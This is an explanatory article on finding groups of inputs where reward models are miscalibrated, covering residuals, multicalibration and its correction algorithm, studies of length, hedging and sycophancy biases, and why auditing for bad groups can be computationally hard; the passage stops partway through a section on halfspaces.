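# Finding hidden groups of inputs on which reward models fail

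## Reward models and the errors that averages hide

A reward model, which some authors call a preference model, scores responses to prompts. Developers train it on human choices so that the responses people prefer score higher, then use it where asking people would take too long. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data.

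The usual measure of a reward model is its average accuracy, the share of human choices it predicts correctly on data kept out of training. This average can stay high while the model is systematically wrong on one kind of prompt or response. If somebody already suspects which kind, a targeted test will show whether they are right, but finding such a failure without a prior suspicion is much harder.

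### From human choices to a predicted preference

Reward models learn from comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response won. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered its early comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. Workers asked to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one instead. The researchers dropped every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the labels don't record how strong each preference was. The labels were also noisy, as Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *From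 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists AI feedback and automatic task checkers as other sources of labels, and notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

A typical reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time and outputs a single number, r. To get from two such scores to a forecast of the vote, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests:

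p = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Equal scores give p = 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is logistic regression on score differences. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than an equally confident correct prediction.

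The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning. An audit must therefore use comparisons to support any claim about probabilities.

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts, in place of a human rater, to say which of two responses is better. It can do the job of a reward model without being trained on comparisons. It usually reads both responses together, so its verdict can depend on which one comes first. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot have this problem, because swapping the responses only changes p to 1 − p. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the judge's stated confidence in the first response as its predicted preference, so the same definitions apply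 to both kinds of model. It lists three biases that earlier work had documented in judges (towards a position, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own model family) and adds that others may remain undocumented.

Frontier developers use both kinds of reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) calls Bradley-Terry reward models the default, but reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 take rewards from models that write out or apply a rubric. It adds that none of these developers reports whether those models' scores are calibrated.

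### Accuracy, calibration and residuals

Accuracy counts a prediction as correct when the response with p above one half is the one the rater chose. It ignores how far above one half p was. Calibration concerns exactly that: among comparisons given predicted preference p, a fraction p should turn out that way, so the first response should win 80% of the comparisons to which the model gives 0.8. To check, an evaluator sorts comparisons into bins by p and measures the gap, in each bin, between the average p and the share of wins. The average of those gaps, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error. (The word has other uses nearby. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define a "calibrated reward" as the share of a base model's responses to the same prompt that a given response outscores.)

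The residual is the label minus the predicted preference, y − p, where y is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. At p = 0.8, a win gives a residual of +0.2 and a loss gives −0.8. The residuals from eight wins and two losses therefore sum to zero, as calibration requires. A group is a set of comparisons selected by a rule that uses only the input, not the label. If the average residual in a group is far from zero, the model's predictions for that group are too high or too low on average.

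An average residual can hide an error or reveal it, depending on how the data is grouped. Suppose a reward model overrates long responses. When the longer response comes first, p is too high and the residuals average below zero. When it comes second, p is too low and they average above zero. These errors cancel when the two sets are pooled, so an evaluator who never splits the data by which response is longer sees an average residual of about zero and misses the problem.

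Early evidence on calibration was encouraging. In 2022 Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap and found that models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. They trusted this result only for data like the training data. On a separate set of test questions their model was right 86% of the time, but it made three confident errors. In each, it scored a polished answer with misleading content above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers suspected that those human-written answers were unlike anything in the training data. Three cases are weak evidence, but they resemble a slice, a coherent group of inputs on which a model does worse than its average.

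Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They tested the Bradley-Terry models listed on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to find the one correct response among four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the last two categories because a small mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

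### A slice in 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a reward model is right on 7,800 of 10,000 comparisons, or 78%. In 400 of the comparisons, one response admits ignorance and the other answers with confidence. The model gets 180 of these right, or 45%, which is worse than chance. It gets 7,620 of the other 9,600 right, or 79.4%, so the group of 400 lowers overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Even if the model got all 400 wrong, overall accuracy would still be 76.2%.

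Calibration can also miss the slice. If the model always gives its favoured response a probability of 0.78 and is right 78% of the time, its overall calibration is perfect. With the favoured response written first in each comparison, the average residual is 0.45 − 0.78 = −0.33 inside the slice and about +0.014 outside it. The 400 residuals inside the slice sum to −132 and the 9,600 outside sum to +132, so they cancel. Thies and colleagues give a parallel from weather forecasting. If it rains on 20% of one kind of day and 40% of another, a forecaster who says 30% for both looks calibrated on the pooled record.

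### Audits that start from a suspect

Current models do fail in this way, and the clearest evidence comes from researchers who first named a suspicious feature and then tested for it.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of AI-written text: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they had a language model rewrite a response to amplify it, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. They used rewrites because ordinary long and short answers, for example, differ in more than length. Any side effect of machine rewriting should appear in both versions. They built 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of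 comparisons, and three LLM judges on the pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The paper calls this a miscalibration rate, although it doesn't involve probabilities. For vagueness and jargon, the rate exceeded 50%, which is worse than random choice. The reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Across the features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

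A reward model can strongly favour a feature without being wrong. The models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people like lists too. On sycophancy, the reward models picked the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but often on different pairs, so they disagreed with people about 40% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely noise in the human votes, since raters were divided on these pairs. The LLM judges erred more clearly here, choosing the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

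The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons where only one response used list formatting, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the share was 54.4%, a slight preference that a model can learn as a rule of thumb. With 100 pairs per feature, the rate for a single model could be off by roughly ten points either way. The rewrites also deliberately exaggerate each feature, so the study measures how a model reacts to jargon, but not how often jargon determines which response it prefers in ordinary use.

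Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided noisy votes by using questions with known answers, drawn from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They tested five reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model built on DeBERTa.

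The length test used school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect answer with either a concise version of the correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded one (477 words). Both versions were equally correct, so accuracy should not have changed. The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. The sycophancy test used only questions the model got right unaided, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and counted how often the model scored that answer highest.

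| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agreement with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

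The older model favours padded answers, while the four newer ones penalise padding so heavily that they score short wrong answers above long right ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested still favoured longer answers in open-ended chat. An auditor who knows that length is a risk therefore still can't tell which way a given model errs, or on which material. The effect of hedging is more consistent. The five models lost 22.6 points on average when answers were hedged, and when both answers to a mathematics question were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of cases.

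The same team found two biases that nobody had reported in reward models. Accuracy changed with the position of the correct option in a list of choices, and scores correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. This correlation was weak on average, at around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

Two attempts at repair greatly reduced specific errors but barely changed average benchmark scores. Fein and colleagues removed from each model's internal activations the direction that tracked length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the five models' mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra comparisons in which the response with the unwanted feature was the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people over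 vagueness fell by almost 23 points, and their average score on the original RewardBench barely moved. A developer watching only the benchmark would have had no reason to make either repair. The leaderboard would not have revealed the problem either, because its top five models differ by about five points, several times the amount by which failures on the 4% slice above lower the average.

### Searching without a list

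These audits find only the failures that someone thought to test for. Researchers already suspected all five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and position bias was known in ordinary language models before anyone looked for it in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also starts with a fixed list of five style-related biases, chosen because earlier work or the paper's own experiments had shown models exploiting them. A longer list helps only to a point, because a failure may require several conditions at once, such as a hedged answer to a medical question late in a long conversation. Twenty yes-or-no features already define 760 groups by two features at a time and 9,120 by three, which is too many to run a human study on each.

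Some recent work uses programs to suggest possible causes of reward model errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from pairs on which a reward model and people disagree, generates candidate explanations, and keeps those that correctly predict how editing the response changes the score. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text for surface features that correlate with a label. On RewardBench 2, it found the familiar patterns of length, formatting and refusal language without being told to look for them. Because the search used the benchmark's own labels and tested no reward model, it can identify shortcuts a model could take but not errors one has made. In the category for instructions with exact constraints, none of its 95 candidate features held up. Either the category has no such patterns or the program's vocabulary was too limited to express them, and the search alone can't show which.

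Two more general approaches don't require a list of suspected groups. Multicalibration, from learning theory, starts with a class of groups, such as those defined by all small decision trees over given features, and requires calibration to hold approximately within every group in the class. A search procedure called an auditor looks through the class for a group whose residuals do not average to zero. The guarantee covers groups no one has thought of, provided they belong to the class, but a group the auditor finds may make no sense to a person. Slice discovery starts from the model's errors. It represents each comparison as a vector of numbers, such as a text embedding, and looks for clusters in which mistakes are common and whose members a person can describe. These clusters are easier to act on, but the method does not guarantee that it has found every group on which the model fails.

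## What multicalibration guarantees

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a definition of fairness. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. In a community where few people repay, the model can give every applicant the same low probability. These predictions match the community's repayment rate, but the lender turns away the applicants who would have repaid. Checking calibration on more named communities would not help, because nobody has listed the qualified applicants as a group. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration on every group that a sufficiently simple rule can pick out. The same requirement works for reward models, with comparisons in place of applicants.

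### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let x be the input of a comparison, y its label and p(x) the predicted preference. Write each group as a function g(x) that equals 1 for members and 0 for all other comparisons, and call the class of groups G. Multiaccuracy, the weaker of the two conditions, requires for every g in G that

|E[g(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

Here E is the average over all comparisons and α is a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Because g is 0 outside the group, the formula adds up the group members' residuals and divides by the size of the whole data set, not the size of the group. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) defines the condition this way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide by the size of the group, which makes a large difference for small groups.

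Multicalibration also looks at the predictions. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bands, such as ten bands of width 0.1. For every g in G and every band B,

|E[g(x) · 1{p(x) in B} · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

where the middle factor is 1 if the prediction lies in the band and 0 if it does not. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies this idea to LLM judges, counting a judge as unbiased along a group when its residuals average zero in every band of confidence.

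Testing each band separately reveals errors that cancel out over the whole group. Suppose raters split evenly on every medical comparison, but the reward model gives 0.9 to half of the comparisons and 0.1 to the rest. The residuals average zero over the group, so the model passes the multiaccuracy test. But they average −0.4 in the top band and +0.4 in the bottom band, so it fails the multicalibration test.

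### Why overlapping groups need a joint correction

An auditor could recalibrate each group separately if there were only a few and they didn't overlap, but groups of comparisons usually overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, each with the longer response listed first, so that p is the predicted probability that the longer response wins. The reward model predicts p = 0.6 for all of them. One group, "long", contains the comparisons whose longer response exceeds 400 words, and another contains those with medical prompts.

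| Comparisons | Number | Wins for the longer response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and medical | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Long only | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Medical only | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Neither | 400 | 340 | 85% |

The longer response wins 600 times out of 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But its predictions are too high for the long group, where the longer response wins 40% of the time, and for the medical group, where the longer response wins 37% of the time.

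Recalibrating the groups separately gives the 200 comparisons that belong to both groups two different predictions, 0.40 and 0.37, both far above the true 25%. Applying both shifts, one after the other, lowers the prediction for these comparisons to 0.17, which is too low. It also leaves predictions for the long group as a whole about 9 points too low, although the first shift had corrected them.

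Another option is to split the data by every combination of memberships, as the table does, and predict the average in each cell. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that this works for a small, fixed set of groups, since n groups create at most 2^n cells. But twenty yes-or-no features create more than a million cells, and most would contain no data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives all small decision trees over the input's features as the typical case of groups too numerous to list.

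### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct the predictions in small steps:

1. Start from any set of predictions, such as those of an existing reward model.
2. Search for a group and a band that violate the tolerance.
3. Add the average residual of the comparisons in that group and band to each of their predictions, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Sort the new predictions into bands and search again. Stop when no violation remains.

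Here is the algorithm on the data above, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a class that contains only the long and medical groups.

Before the first update, the 500 long comparisons have an average residual of −0.20. They are half the data, so their violation is −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10. The medical group's violation is −0.07. The long group's violation is larger, so the algorithm lowers the prediction for every long comparison from 0.60 to 0.40.

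**Update 2.** In the band that contains 0.40, the medical group has 200 members. The model predicts 80 wins for them, but the data show 50, so the violation is −30/1,000 = −0.03. The algorithm lowers these 200 predictions by 0.15 to 0.25, the group's actual win rate in this band.

**Update 3.** The 300 long comparisons whose prediction is still 0.40 are now the only ones in their band. The longer response won 150 of them, against a predicted 120, so the violation is +0.03. Before update 2, this error cancelled the opposite error on the medical comparisons. The algorithm raises the predictions to 0.50.

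The algorithm then stops, because the prediction of 0.60 was already correct for the remaining 100 medical comparisons. All 600 comparisons that belong to at least one group now have the right prediction.

The other 400 comparisons still have a prediction of 0.60, although the longer response wins 85% of them. They belong to neither group, so the algorithm never adjusted their predictions. Overall calibration has become worse, because the predictions now average 0.50 while the true rate is 0.60. Including "all comparisons" as a group fixes this. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) makes this part of its assumptions about the class.

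### Why the algorithm stops

Correcting the predictions for one group can worsen calibration on another, so we need a proof that the process ends. The proof uses the average squared error, E[(y − p)²], which falls at every update.

Suppose the comparisons in the violating group and band make up a fraction β of the data and have an average residual δ. Adding δ to a prediction changes its squared error from (y − p)² to (y − p − δ)², a fall of 2δ(y − p) − δ². Over these comparisons y − p averages δ, so the average fall is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Over the whole data set,

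fall in squared error = βδ²

A violation means β|δ| is greater than α. Since β is at most 1, βδ² is at least (βδ)², which is greater than α². Every update therefore lowers the squared error by more than α². The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/α² updates, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 never increases the squared error, because every label is either 0 or 1.

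In the example, the three updates lower the squared error by 0.02, 0.0045 and 0.003, from 0.24 to 0.2125. The proof does not depend on the number of groups, so the limit on updates is the same for two groups as for infinitely many, although a larger class makes each search harder.

By the same argument, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most 6α higher. If the correction changes the predictions a lot, the error goes down.

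Results are less clear-cut on limited data, because an auditor must estimate each average residual and can fit noise. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, tested this on simulated data. The corrected models had a lower squared error than the uncorrected ones, but ordinary boosting, which adds small corrections to minimise squared error alone, had a lower error still. Dividing the data into more groups and bands improved calibration but slightly raised the squared error. Ye and Li recommend stopping early, and found cross-validation, which tests each candidate stopping point on held-out data, reliable for choosing when to stop.

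### Groups that nobody named

Kim and colleagues showed how much an unnamed group can gain, using a network that classified photographs of faces by gender. They corrected the network with 855 labelled photographs from a set balanced by gender and skin tone. Their auditor, a simple linear model called a ridge regression, used a compressed representation of each image to predict where the network was wrong, and received no information about skin tone.

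After five updates, the error rate on the test photographs fell from 9.9% to 3.9% overall and from 39.8% to 12.5% for dark-skinned women. Only about 90 of the 415 people in the test set were dark-skinned women, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement is too large to be noise. Kim and colleagues also looked at the photographs the auditor scored highest. These showed both light-skinned and dark-skinned women in the first round and dark-skinned women in the second, so the auditor's output helped to identify the group.

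The correction raised the error rate for men from 0.4% to 1.8%. In another test, on a less balanced set of photographs, it raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2% and lowered the rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee for every group the auditor checks, but it allows a group's error rate to rise to three times its original value plus an amount that depends on the tolerance.

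The groups in the class depend on what the auditor can see. When the auditor used the network's internal representations, the final error rate for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. A representation learned for one task may discard information that would reveal the network's mistakes. For a reward model, decision trees over length and formatting can't pick out answers with a wrong drug dose, and trying more trees won't help. The class also can't contain every conceivable group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this would require essentially perfect predictions, which no small sample can support.

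### How small groups escape

Under the definition used so far, the size of a violation is the group's bias multiplied by its share of the data. A group that makes up 1% of the comparisons and has a 30-point bias contributes 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.01. No group of that size can fail at that tolerance, because a residual is never larger than 1.

The 400 comparisons in the earlier example of a hidden slice made up 4% of the data and had an average residual of −0.33, so their violation is 0.013, just enough to fail. They all fell in one band because the model gave every comparison the same prediction. If they were spread evenly over four bands with the same average residual in each, the violation in each band would be only 0.0033 and the slice would pass. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* avoids this problem by adding up a group's absolute violations over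 all bands before comparing the total with the tolerance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the average residual per member. They were concerned that a predictor could otherwise spread its predictions over many values, with too few people at each for any error to count. Their guarantee applies to groups above a chosen minimum size and exempts a small fraction of each group, because some bands may contain few members. Limiting the average per member is stricter and can require many more updates. Correcting a 5-point bias in 1% of the data lowers the squared error by only 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so the proof allows up to 40,000 such corrections.

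Ye and Li take a middle course and divide the violation by the square root of the group's share, β, which leaves √β · |δ|. Its square, βδ², is the amount by which correcting the group lowers the squared error. At a tolerance of α, they therefore ignore a violation only if correcting it would lower the squared error by α² or less.

The table compares the three rules at a tolerance of 0.01, for a group whose predictions all lie in one band. The middle column assumes that the auditor always finds the largest scaled violation.

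| Group's share of the data | Bias allowed, weighted by share | Bias allowed, weighted by square root of share | Bias allowed, per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 2.2 points | 1 point |
| 4% | 25 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 1% | any | 10 points | 1 point |
| 0.1% | any | 32 points | 1 point, if above the minimum size |

"Multicalibrated to within 0.01" can therefore mean very different things for a narrow slice, such as hedged answers to medical questions in long conversations.

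### Calibration without accuracy

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a group and still be useless for predicting individual choices in it. Suppose a reward model gives the longer response a 0.5 probability of winning in each of 200 medical comparisons. The longer response wins all 100 comparisons about doses and loses all 100 about symptoms. The model is calibrated on the medical comparisons as a whole, but it never favors the response that wins. It violates multicalibration only if the class of groups also contains one that separates doses from symptoms. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example of this form to argue for rich classes.

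Kim and colleagues prove a condition under which multiaccuracy does imply accuracy. Let S be a set of inputs that makes up a share γ of the data, and suppose some function in the class comes within τ, on average over all the data, of reproducing the correct labels on S and being zero elsewhere. The error rate on S is then at most

2(α + τ)/γ

With α = 0.01 and a perfect match (τ = 0), the limit is 10% for a set that makes up 20% of the data. For a set that makes up 2%, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. So the result requires a large set and a class rich enough to predict the labels almost by itself. It also assumes that each input has one fixed label, which is often untrue of human preferences.

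High accuracy does not ensure calibration on groups either. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had lower squared error than linear models but larger bias on particular groups.

### Swap multicalibration and two related guarantees

When the error is summed over bands, the group can either stay fixed or change from band to band. In ordinary multicalibration, the auditor adds up each group's absolute violations over all bands and reports the largest total. In swap multicalibration, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced, the auditor takes the largest absolute violation for any group in each band and adds these up. Suppose there are ten groups and ten bands, and each group has a violation of 0.005 in a different band and none elsewhere. The ordinary error is 0.005 and the swap error is 0.05. A low swap error therefore means that most predictions lie in bands where no group in the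 class has a large violation. A low ordinary error guarantees this only for one group at a time, so every band could still have a large violation for some group. The stronger guarantee takes little extra work, because the correction algorithm already searches each band separately, and Gopalan and colleagues show that its output is swap multicalibrated. The distinction disappears under the definition given earlier, which sets a separate tolerance for each group and band.

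Multicalibration also lets developers use one predictor to make decisions under many loss functions. A loss function assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and developers usually train a new model when the penalties change. They don't need to retrain an omnipredictor, because a fixed formula for each loss converts the model's predictions into decisions that do nearly as well as the best function in the class for that loss. Earlier work showed that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors for all convex losses, a broad family that includes squared error and the logistic loss used to train reward models. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the swap versions of multicalibration and omniprediction are equivalent. The result doesn't extend to every non-convex loss.

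Outcome indistinguishability describes the guarantee in terms of simulated labels. The simulation replaces the rater's choice in each comparison with a random one, which picks the first response with probability p(x). If the model is multicalibrated, no test built from the groups in the class can reliably distinguish the simulated choices from the real ones, even if the test uses the model's predictions. Multiaccuracy guarantees this only for tests that don't use the predictions.

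### The class searched and the class protected

The algorithm's guarantee can also cover groups that its auditor doesn't search, though with a looser bound. Suppose the auditor checks only groups of the form "longer than t words", for every t, and finds no violation above α. The comparisons between 300 and 500 words are those above 300 minus those above 500. Their violation is the difference between two numbers that are each at most α in size, so it is at most 2α.

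Ye and Li show that the protected class contains every function that the algorithm can build, or approach, by adding up multiples of the functions its auditor searches. If the auditor searches small decision trees, these sums form a much richer class than the trees themselves, but they add little to a fixed list of groups and may not include the overlap of two groups. Suppose we split comparisons by whether they are long and whether they are medical, which gives four equal parts, all with the same prediction. The residuals average +0.2 where comparisons are both long and medical or neither, and −0.2 where they are only one of the two. The average is then zero over the long group, the medical group and the whole data set, so an auditor that searches only these three finds nothing. A decision tree that splits on length and then on topic would find the error.

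The bound for the larger class depends on how good the auditor is. Ye and Li assume that at each step the auditor finds a violation at least κ times as large as the largest one in the protected class, where each violation is scaled by the square root of the group's share of the data. When the algorithm stops, the scaled violation of any group in the protected class is at most 2α/κ. With a tolerance of α = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, a group that makes up 1% of the data can have a 40-point bias, four times the figure in the table. An audit that finds nothing doesn't measure κ, so either the model has no large violations or the auditor is too weak to find them.

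## Why searching for a bad group can be computationally hard

The correction algorithm described above repeatedly searches for a group and a band that violate the tolerance, until none remain. With two groups, an auditor can check both. Suppose instead that a developer tags each comparison with forty yes-or-no features and defines each group by a rule that requires, forbids or ignores each feature. There are 3^40 possible rules, or about 12 billion billion, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all. A better search algorithm might skip most of the rules, but for many natural group classes, no fast algorithm can reliably find the bad groups unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false.

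### Auditing as a prediction problem

An auditor looks for a group whose residuals do not average to zero. This is the same task as looking for a rule that predicts the sign of the residuals better than chance, if larger residuals count for more.

To see why, let r = y − p be the residual of a comparison, and let h(x) be a rule that outputs +1 or −1. If the rule gets the sign of the residual right, h(x) · r equals |r|. If it gets the sign wrong, h(x) · r equals −|r|. Adding up over all comparisons gives

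sum of h(x) · r = (sum of |r|) − 2 × (sum of |r| over the rule's mistakes)

The sum of |r| is the same for every rule, so the rule that minimizes the weighted mistakes also maximizes the sum on the left, which means it best separates positive residuals from negative ones. Okoroafor uses this identity to turn the search for a group into ordinary classification with weighted examples.

In the earlier data set of 1,000 comparisons, the model always predicts 0.6 and the longer response wins 600 times. Each win has a residual of +0.4 and each loss has one of −0.6, so the absolute residuals sum to 480. A rule that always outputs +1 is wrong about the 400 losses, whose absolute residuals sum to 240. This is half the total, which is chance level. A rule that outputs −1 for the 500 long comparisons and +1 for the rest is wrong about 200 wins and 100 losses, whose absolute residuals sum to 80 + 60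 = 140, or 29% of the total. This is 100 below chance level, and dividing by the 1,000 comparisons gives 0.10, the size of the long group's violation.

### The equivalence with agnostic learning

Kearns, Neel and colleagues proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018) that auditing and learning are equally hard. They studied classifiers that accept or reject people, and measured a group's violation as its share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. "Fairness gerrymandering" is their term for unfairness that shows up only when attributes are combined, as in the earlier example where errors on long and medical comparisons cancelled within each group.

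The same arithmetic applies to a reward model if we replace the classifier's decisions with the raters' choices. Suppose the first response wins half of all comparisons and the reward model predicts a preference of 0.5 for every comparison. A group's violation is then its share of the data times the gap between the first response's win rate in that group and 0.5.

The learning problem in the equivalence is weak agnostic learning. A learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If the best rule in the class exceeds 50% accuracy by some margin, the learner must return a rule that exceeds 50% by some smaller margin. The learning is "weak" because a small margin is enough, and "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any rule in the class fits the labels well.

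**From a group to a rule.** Suppose a group makes up a share α of the data and the first response wins there at a rate of 1/2 + β. Predict that the first response wins inside the group and loses outside it. This rule is right with probability

1/2 + 2αβ

For example, suppose the group contains 200 of 1,000 comparisons and has a win rate of 70%. The rule is right on 140 comparisons inside the group. Outside it, the first response wins 360 of the 800 comparisons, so the rule is right on the 440 it loses. In total the rule is right on 580 comparisons, or 58%, which matches 1/2 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.2. A bad group therefore always gives a rule that beats chance, and a good learner will find that rule or another that does.

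**From a rule to a group.** Suppose a learner returns a rule that is right 58% of the time. The rule's output splits the comparisons into two parts. The residuals sum to zero over the whole data set, so the two parts have violations of equal size and opposite sign, here +0.04 and −0.04. Either part is a group that fails at a tolerance of 0.01.

Anyone with a learner can therefore build an auditor, and the reverse also holds. To solve a learning problem with balanced labels, one can give the auditor a predictor that always outputs 0.5 and turn the group it finds into a rule. Kearns and colleagues prove both directions for classifiers that accept half of all people, assuming only that the class of groups contains the complement of each group. The same result covers false positive rates, because an auditor can restrict the data to people whose true label is negative. *On Computationally Efficient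 Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) extends the equivalence to calibration. Auditing a weighted calibration error and agnostic learning reduce to each other, with only a constant factor lost in the size of the error.

### Hard in the worst case, often workable in practice

Learning theorists already had many proofs that agnostic learning is hard, and the equivalence turns them into proofs about auditing. Kearns and colleagues list three group classes for which, under standard assumptions, no auditor can handle every distribution of data in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size:

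- conjunctions, such as "long and medical and hedged"
- linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off
- polynomial threshold functions of bounded degree

A moderate sample is enough to estimate every group's violation, but finding the right group to look at is hard. If one conjunction of conditions predicted every label perfectly, a learner could find it quickly by starting with all possible conditions and striking out each one that some positive example fails. This method fails when the best conjunction is right only 58% of the time, because a few noisy examples can make the learner strike out the conditions that matter.

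The length of the rules also matters. Forty features give 79,040 conjunctions of exactly three conditions and about 21 million of exactly five, few enough for a computer to check them all. An auditor that considers only short rules can therefore search exhaustively and know that it has not missed any of them. The hardness results apply when the rules can be long or when the features are continuous, as in a text embedding.

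The equivalence holds separately for each distribution, so a method that learns well on a particular data set can also audit well on that data set. Boosting, logistic regression and neural networks routinely learn rules that are hard to learn in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues tested this on Communities and Crime, a public data set in which they treated 18 attributes as protected. Using linear regression in place of a perfect learner, they trained classifiers that had useful accuracy and roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by linear thresholds on those attributes.

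But a heuristic search provides much stronger evidence when it finds a group than when it finds nothing. Anyone can check a reported group by measuring its average residual on fresh comparisons, however the auditor found it, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) points out that the linear regression used in such experiments has no theoretical guarantee. It raises a similar problem with commercial optimisation software, which can search for the worst group directly. These programs use numerical shortcuts and aggressive pruning to run faster, so a result that no bad group exists is not a proof.

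Ye and Li note that earlier papers often overlooked this gap. Some assumed that the auditor searches exactly the class that the guarantee covers. Others left the class unspecified, so the guarantee in effect covers whichever groups happen to have small violations when the stopping rule ends the search. A developer who reports such a guarantee can't say in advance which failures it rules out.

### Halfspaces and Gaussian data

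The worst-case proofs allow the data to follow any distribution, so the search might be easier on real data. Hsu and colleagues studied this possibility for halfspaces, which are groups defined by a linear threshold. Halfspaces matter for reward models because a linear classifier applied to a text embedding picks out such a group. To make the data as simple as possible, Hsu and colleagues assumed that the features are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution.

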